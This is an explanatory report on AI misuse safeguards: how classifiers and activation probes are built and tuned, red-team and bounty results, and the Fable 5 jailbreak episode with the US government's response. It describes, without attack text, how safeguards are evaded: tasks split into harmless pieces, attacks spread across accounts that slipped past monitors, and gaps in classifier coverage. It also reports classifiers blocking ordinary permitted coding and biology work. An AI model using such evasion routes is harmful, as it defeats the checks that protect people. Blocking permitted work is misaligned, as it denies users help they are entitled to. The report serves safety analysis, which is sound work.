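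Some harmful projects, such as the French-speaking hacktivist's search engine for stolen records, don't look like any category on the list. Building a search engine is ordinary programming, and the nearest entry seems to be identifying people from open sources, which Anthropic classes as low-risk. To include such a project in a test, someone at Anthropic would have had to think of it first.

Other categories change after testing ends. For example, Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. That set of flaws changes whenever another company releases a better model, so the right answer to a test question in June could be wrong by autumn.

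Changing what a classifier blocks can also be slow. After Fable 5's release, Anthropic spent several weeks revising the model's biology classifier, largely to stop it from blocking harmless questions. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, then produced new training data and retrained it. The company might move faster to stop a new kind of crime, but criminals could exploit the gap until the revised classifier was in place.

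### Projects split into harmless pieces

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used AI to get remote jobs under fake identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. A classifier that checks each conversation separately has little basis for blocking these requests, and a test that grades each answer separately would record no failure.

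Testers do check for attempts to split a task across requests within one conversation. Anthropic's attacking model could divide a task into smaller chunks, and 10a Labs found that the classifiers detected the broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. Anthropic's reviewers also saw the underlying model refuse later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to.

Misuse spread over several accounts is harder to test for because no single conversation contains enough of it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, built for difficult hacking tasks, that evaded standard monitors. The paper also describes a monitor that tracks activity across accounts. It caught such attacks 30% earlier than standard monitors did, with almost no extra delay for about 99% of traffic.

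Before release, a developer has no real traffic to search for these links. It can simulate accounts, but it has to guess how criminals would divide the work and what honest users would be doing at the same time. A fraud project might be easy to spot among a hundred simulated accounts but go unnoticed among millions of real ones. Much of this detection work therefore has to wait until after release, when Anthropic can search the 30 days of traffic it keeps.

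### New tools around the same model

A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it. A chatbot can explain how to scan a network. If someone connects the same model to a command line, it can run the scan and use the results to choose its next step. Attack frameworks such as Artex make this connection, and programmers can keep improving the frameworks long after a developer has finished testing its model.

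Safeguards that hold with one set of tools may not hold with another, especially if the new tools divide up the work differently or let the model work for longer. In the Fable 5 bounties, participants worked inside a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and could add some tools of their own. Trajectory Labs built custom software for its Firefox attack, and AISI had to adapt its methods substantially to test long tasks.

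Test results for the same model differ even between Anthropic's own products. Anthropic sent Fable 5 a set of harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly 98.51% of the time in the claude.ai app, where standing instructions guide its behavior, and 96.94% of the time through a direct connection without those instructions, so it failed about twice as often without them. A company that builds its own product on Fable 5 starts from the less protected version. Anthropic also updates the instructions and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models, and it describes these results as a snapshot from early June.

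### Faults in the safeguards themselves

Safeguards are software, so they can have bugs or wrong settings. If part of a product never sends its text to the classifier that detects misuse, even a perfect classifier can't block anything there. Testers could miss this no matter how many prompts they send by the usual route.

Government testers found faults like this in 2025. That May, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other tools on a person's behalf. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers or change how it enforced its policies. Others were about configuration faults, which let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

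The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that another user's agent could access and impersonated that user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The flaws endangered users rather than helping them do harm, so strictly speaking they were not failures of misuse safeguards.

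But how CAISI found the flaws is relevant to both. Its team first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections blocked the way. The team then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A software tester working alone might have dismissed the flaws, and an AI tester might never have found them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The two institutes found vulnerabilities both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards, because patching that attack alone would not have fixed the underlying weakness. Anthropic doesn't say how long its repairs took, and OpenAI gives a time only for the ChatGPT Agent flaws, so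 a repair time of one business day may not be typical.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government testers help that criminals don't get, including early versions of safeguards and models with some or all protections removed. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts, and Anthropic let testers see the classifiers' scores. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Without this help, criminals would have found some of these faults much harder to discover, and a short bounty with ordinary access would probably miss them. Anthropic says that working with the same testers over a long period uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than a single evaluation could.

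### What a clean result is worth

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards on every system it had tested, although the UK government also reported that safeguards were improving. Given that record, a test that finds no jailbreak is better evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find than that none exist. The Fable 5 bounties suggest that a criminal making quick attempts by hand would probably not get much help with hacking. They are weaker evidence about a well-funded team with automated tools and several months to work, and no evidence about scams. Amazon researchers reported a bypass within days of the launch, though Anthropic considered it minor.

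Testing is still useful because it stops many of the easiest attacks. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful hacking requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to get past its safeguards. Sixteen of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and VentureBeat reports that the findings let engineers fix weaknesses before launch.

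Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades", unlikely to stop attackers with enough time and money. But slowing attackers down also makes them easier to catch. Towards the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI could carry on because OpenAI had switched off its bans. A criminal doing the same would probably have been banned before finishing, provided that OpenAI acted on the flags and the criminal couldn't open another account.

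## How do classifiers work, and how well have they performed?

Fable 5 gave far less help to Anthropic's automated attacker than Opus 4.8 did, and its new classifiers were probably the main reason. Classifiers can now catch most of what developers train them to catch, and they cost much less to run than in 2025. It is harder to keep them from blocking harmless requests, because criminals make up such a small share of users that even an accurate classifier blocks many more honest people than criminals, and because in computer security an honest request can look exactly like an attack.

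### From written rules to a blocked answer

In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues published Anthropic's basic method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The method was meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Classifiers start with a constitution, a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the classifier should block help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production, but allow lists of common medicines and explanations of school chemistry. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifier would block too many harmless questions.

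Next, a language model without refusal training writes thousands of requests under the constitution's headings, with both harmful and harmless answers. The researchers use software to translate and reword these examples and add known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in another language or in disguise. Another model generates new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.

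They then take an existing language model and train it on these examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The classifier that checks answers has to do this while the guarded model is still writing. Suppose an answer has *T* tokens (words or pieces of words), and the label *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After each token *k*, the classifier has seen only the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, but it must estimate the label for the whole answer. The training minimises

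*L* = Σₖ BCE(*y*, *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁…*t*ₖ)) + *λL*ₙₜₚ

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *T*. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that is small when the estimate is close to the label and very large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The last term, weighted by *λ*, makes the classifier keep practising ordinary next-word prediction, which steadies the training. An answer that begins "To purify the compound, you will need" might continue with a school experiment or a nerve agent, so a good classifier gives it a middling score until the next few words settle the matter.

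Finally, the developer chooses a threshold. If the score rises above it at any token, the system stops the answer, sometimes mid-sentence. One mistaken high score will end a harmless answer, and longer answers have more chances for such a mistake.

### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues reported two main results, from different versions of the system. To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, for rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One entry seemed to succeed, but only because a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

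The prototype also refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers trained a more practical version and tested it with automated jailbreak attempts, including kinds that were new to it. The guarded model refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Unlike the prototype, which had withstood thousands of hours of human effort, this version had passed only automated tests.

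### A cheaper successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a redesign. The older system had one classifier that read requests and another that read answers on their own. But "simmer for 40 minutes, then strain" could be about chicken stock or a poison, and only the request shows which. The new "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request.

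Reading everything this closely increased the computing required by half, so the researchers added an initial check that needs less computing. In the final design, this check is a linear probe, which uses the guarded model's internal activity instead of the text. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score, *z* = *Wᵀψ* + *b*, where *ψ* is the activations, *W* the weights and *b* the constant. During training, the researchers average the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't trigger a block.

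The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier uses roughly 8 billion.

In the tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to a separate classifier, built from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Suppose positive scores point towards harm and the threshold is zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, which is below the threshold, so the answer continues.

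The researchers tested each stage of the redesign with human red-teamers. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
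| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers need less computing. The final design adds less than 1% to the computing required, assuming the older design added about as much as the 2025 system did.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, but none that answered all eight questions. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but would still have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards during the project. The bounty turned up no universal jailbreak for the version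 with two separate classifiers, but experts working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Most of the fall in false positives seems to have come from something other than the new design, perhaps better training or a different threshold. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they rebuilt the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

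### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even a classifier with a refusal rate of 0.05% may block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are probably rare. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones, it blocks 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones (0.5% of 9,999,000), so only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

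In general, if a share *b* of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share *c* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, the share of blocks that are correct is

*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the example, *b* is 1 in 10,000, so for every harmful request there are 9,999 harmless ones that the classifier could wrongly block. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, one-fiftieth of its current level.

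The developer can also move the threshold. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two show what a lower or higher threshold might do:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (blocks less) | 90% | 0.05% | 100 | 5,000 | 15% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 50,000 | 2% |
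| Low (blocks more) | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 500,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one stops another 90 harmful requests but blocks another 45,000 harmless ones, or 500 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one blocks another 50,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Blocking that many might be worth it if the harmful request could lead to an epidemic, but hardly if it would produce one more phishing email.

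In the example, about 49 out of 50 requests blocked at the middle threshold are harmless, so a developer shouldn't close an account because of a single block.

### How Fable 5 handles a flagged request

Fable 5's two-stage safeguards against hacking follow the 2026 design, with a probe as the first check. To train them, Anthropic collected harmful hacking conversations and altered these to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then added attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents because it thinks widespread abuse would depend on them.

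When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Software that connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its programmer has arranged for another model to take over.

Handing the request to Opus 4.8 makes false positives less disruptive, since a programmer whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model. But a criminal can sometimes get help too. In Anthropic's test with an automated attacker, Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards completed more than half of the mostly simple hacking tasks.

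At launch, the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. This figure includes Fable 5's classifiers for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, as well as those for hacking. If a typical session had ten requests and blocks fell at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests, the same as the false-positive rate in the invented example. But blocks probably cluster in the sessions of people who work on security or biology, so most users would see none and a few would see them often.

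### Four kinds of hacking request

Anthropic's four groups of cyber requests determine what Fable 5's hacking classifiers should do:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, hiding malware from antivirus software, sabotaging a water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network during a security test, turning a flaw into a working attack, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
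| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Writing secure code, fixing bugs, investigating a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic classifies an activity as prohibited if it helps attackers much more than defenders, is plainly criminal, or could cause very serious harm. This hinders some defenders, such as security testers, who regularly try to evade a client's antivirus software to see whether it works.

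High-risk dual use is harder to deal with because whether a request is legitimate may depend on facts outside the conversation. A security tester with a signed contract and a criminal with a stolen password could type exactly the same request. More training can't teach a classifier to tell them apart if the text is identical, so Anthropic blocks both.

The safety margin falls mostly in the low-risk group. It catches some harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, and it also makes jailbreaks less effective. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful ones start at 70, and the classifier blocks everything above 40. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points would get a request that should score 55 past the classifier, but that request was probably harmless. A request that should score 75 would still score 55 and be blocked. A stronger jailbreak could still get the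 harmful request through.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. A classifier it added after a jailbreak in June led to still more false positives in routine coding. Complaints began at launch. According to SC Media, the security veteran Matt Suiche said that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic lists secure coding as benign.

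Anthropic loosened the rules with Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September. This model is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which computers run it. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the finished program. The new rule is probably also easier to apply, because a classifier can detect whether a request contains source code but can't easily determine whether another company's model could find the same flaw.

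Under Fable 5.1's looser rules, some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The looser rules don't seem to have made the model much easier to misuse. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. Trajectory Labs, which had got past similar safeguards before Fable 5's release, sent Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from that model alone.

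If both results hold up, many of the blocks that Anthropic removed added little protection. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model, because Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking. Its November successor, Fable 5.2, also has strong hacking and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

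### Why biology is easier to filter

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, yet all its classifiers together affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic could block this much without disrupting many users because most of them rarely ask about biology. It could not have done the same with computer security, since any programmer who builds a login page has to think about passwords and break-ins.

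Most harmless biology questions look quite different from dangerous ones. A patient's question about a blood test doesn't resemble a request to make a virus more infectious. But a programmer who asks why a piece of code crashes might be asking exactly what an attacker would ask, because a crash is often the first sign of an exploitable flaw.

The changes to the biology filter fit this explanation. On 7 August, after several weeks of rewriting and retraining, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related handovers to a weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and Anthropic says the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. That would have been very hard if harmless and dangerous questions had looked alike.

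In September, Axios repeated the 85% figure, listing it among the improvements that came with Fable 5.1. The figure probably refers to the August change rather than a further cut, because Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

Biology requests are easier to filter only when the users aren't biologists. Anthropic says helpful and harmful research are often hard to tell apart, since making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. After the August change, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A developer can try to vet the fairly small profession that sends ambiguous biology requests, but ambiguous computing requests come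 from a large share of the people who write software.

For the same reason, the low false-positive rates that Sharma, Cunningham and their colleagues reported are not a reliable guide to how often hacking classifiers would flag honest users. Their classifiers screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which very few honest users need.

### OpenAI's approach

Cunningham and colleagues describe earlier OpenAI systems that also worked in two stages. A fast filter picked out conversations about a dangerous subject, such as biology, and a slower classifier then examined those. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, checked for signs of harm from the start.

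The two companies' designs have since become more alike. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations and used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks that its safeguards should cover. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers therefore have about a fifth as many of these requests left to catch (8.5% rather than 41%).

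OpenAI also improved its safeguards' ability to use context from a user's other conversations. This could help where Anthropic's four groups work worst, when a single request doesn't show who is asking or why. For example, a request to test a login page is more suspicious if the user spent the previous day asking how to sell stolen passwords.

These figures can't show whose safeguards are better, because OpenAI's 91.5% measures how often the model refuses on OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, while Anthropic's main results come from models with classifiers switched on, facing different attacks. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for Astra in its announcement, but warns that safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious link to security. Long tasks would be a problem for any system that checks continuously, because each step is another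 chance for a false alarm.

### Must a small classifier fall behind?

Developers keep classifiers small because running a second large model on every request would be slow and expensive. But a small classifier may miss a disguised request that a more powerful model can interpret, and may then fail to detect that the model's answer is dangerous. If the models that developers sell improve faster than the classifiers they can afford to run, each generation of models should be easier to misuse than the last.

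One weakness in this argument is that recognising something is often easier than doing it. A customs officer can learn to spot a forged passport without being able to make one. This helps less when recognising the danger takes expert judgement, such as deciding whether a flaw in a program is new and serious.

The classifier also doesn't have to be so small. In the 2026 design, the probe passes only about one conversation in 18 to the classifier. A developer could therefore use a classifier that costs 18 times as much per conversation and spend about the same as running a small one on all traffic. Small models are also improving, and Anthropic moved its classifiers from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 during the project.

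A probe is the most direct response to disguised requests. If the guarded model has to interpret a disguised request in order to answer it, some trace of that interpretation should appear in its activations, where a probe can detect it. The probe can be simple because the guarded model has already done the difficult part.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. Their probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. The probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. That combination also beat the two separate classifiers together, which took more compute to run.

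But the attacks in this test were recorded in advance, so nobody was adjusting them to fool the probe. The comparison also covered only one guarded model, so it can't show whether probes keep up as models grow more capable. The probe wrongly flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Reading a model's activations also can't reveal information the model doesn't have. If someone asks for one innocent-looking piece of a harmful project, the activations may not show what the piece is for. They also can't show whether a security tester has really signed a contract.

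So far, stronger models have not been easier to misuse for hacking. Fable 5 is much more capable than Opus 4.8, but it resisted Anthropic's automated attacker far better. Better classifiers were part of the reason, but Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch, and it accepted many more false positives than before.

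## What happened when a model with expert hacking skills was released to the public?

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of its hacking safeguards, and the US government had responded by restricting who could use the model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra classifier. The public evidence suggests the bypass gave the researchers little that weaker models couldn't, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials acted before the company published it.

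### Three days in June

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 June, warned that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas like hacking "could be misused to cause serious damage". Anthropic therefore released Fable 5, which has hacking safeguards, to the public. Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which defenders use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software. Testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

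Soon after the launch, an online figure called Pliny the Liberator, known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It said Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the classifiers. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content.

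The two sides disagreed partly about what "jailbreak" means. In the ordinary sense, getting past refusal training is a jailbreak, because refusal training is also a safeguard. Anthropic used the word more narrowly, for a method that defeats the core safeguards and gives real help with a serious attack. Pliny's screenshots probably didn't show that, though outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of which answers came from Fable 5.

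The Amazon finding had much larger consequences. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is not clear whether any of them had found a jailbreak themselves.

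Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but was told no details of the threat. Anthropic left them up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence.

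US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign users in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter gave a reason for the restrictions but no evidence. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, beyond citing the laws that allowed them. An essay on the Harvard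 Law Review blog calls his choice of rule odd because the rule deals specifically with military intelligence, while the order applied to every foreigner.

Officials gave reporters more detail. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one said that the Commerce Department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, which alarmed the administration. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. In this account, Anthropic dismissed the jailbreak as an isolated case, and the government would not have intervened if the company had moved to fix it or paused access. An official also told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic because other companies' models had not passed the bar that Mythos set, so the government did not consider them national security threats.

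Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the rules did not require them to. Members of Congress had already asked for the technical evaluation and factual basis in June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

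The government also had reasons to distrust Anthropic that were unrelated to the jailbreak. The two were in a court fight after the administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" following a dispute over military use of its models. They also disagreed about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. Officials reportedly suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

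If that report is right, the jailbreak may have been only the trigger for the order, and the order's severity is a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was.

### What the bypass unlocked

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

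Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, agreed that the finding was minor. After reading Amazon's report, she told Axios that the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from AI. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that she called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Her opinion carries some weight because she had read the report, although Anthropic showed it to her.

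The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but weaker evidence about what else the same method could have unlocked. Using the method on easy problems doesn't show whether it would also work on hard ones. To find out, testers would have to try it on problems that only a model like Fable 5 can solve and see whether the classifiers still blocked it. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

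Anthropic considers the whole finding a borderline case, in which the researchers reached only the safety margin. However, its list of high-risk dual uses includes developing exploits, and it says it blocks models from generating them automatically. Demonstration code for one easy flaw may not deserve the high-risk label, but it was closer to what the classifiers were supposed to stop than the search for flaws was.

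### The repair and its cost

The two sides took two and a half weeks to agree on a fix. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the problem "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

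By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the method does get through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 70 would get through. That would matter a lot for a dangerous jailbreak, but not much for one that unlocks only what Haiku 4.5 will do anyway. The 99% figure covers only the method in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations.

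CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. This is the closest thing to a public verdict from the government's testers, and it comes from the company they were testing. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so this would not contradict the finding, but it would make Kessler's reference to CAISI harder to understand. He did not say what CAISI had concluded in June.

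Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. It also promised to give government testers early access to both the models and their safeguards, and it opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

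The repair caused more false positives during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had warned of this but did not say how many more to expect. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had come back less intelligent. The developer paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking company found the model unchanged. A classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

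### Did the safeguards fail?

On one reading, the safeguards failed within days. Anthropic had said publicly that the underlying model was dangerous and that strong safeguards made it fit for release. Thousands of hours of testing had missed a way around those safeguards that Amazon's researchers found within two or three days of the release. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. If friendly researchers could find the method so quickly, a hostile group might have found it too, without telling anyone.

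Officials also had to decide before they could know how much of the model's hacking skill the method unlocked. If it had unlocked all of it, each day the model stayed online would have given attackers time to find flaws in the systems of banks or power companies, and Anthropic could not have taken back what they learned. A short pause while experts checked would have been a reasonable precaution. The government had apparently asked for something like that on Friday before it sent the letter.

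Anthropic holds that the bypass was minor and exposed nothing new, and that the company moved quickly to fix it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had expected narrow jailbreaks and had designed its safeguards to keep them narrow and to make broad ones very hard to find. By that standard, the safeguards worked. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way.

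The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how severe the jailbreak was. Weaker models could do the same things, the one outside expert who spoke publicly after reading the report was unimpressed, and the government has published nothing to the contrary. The government may have unpublished evidence, but it let the model return after a repair aimed at this one method. Officials probably would not have done so if they still believed the wider safeguards were failing.

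The claim that the fix was quick is harder to judge. Anthropic knew about the method by 12 June and announced the new classifier on 30 June, but did not say when the classifier was ready. Nobody could use Fable 5 in the meantime, so the delay exposed no one. Without the order, though, the model might have stayed online with a known gap for some of those 18 days, and it is unclear how fast Anthropic would have acted. A delay of 18 days would be far too long for a more serious jailbreak.

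The episode also changed how later models reached the public. In late June, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, because the government had asked it to stagger the launch. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the norm. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate. A person familiar with the June order described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Under such a regime, a developer that receives a new report of a jailbreak needs to be able to explain to officials within hours how serious the jailbreak is.

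### A scale for jailbreaks

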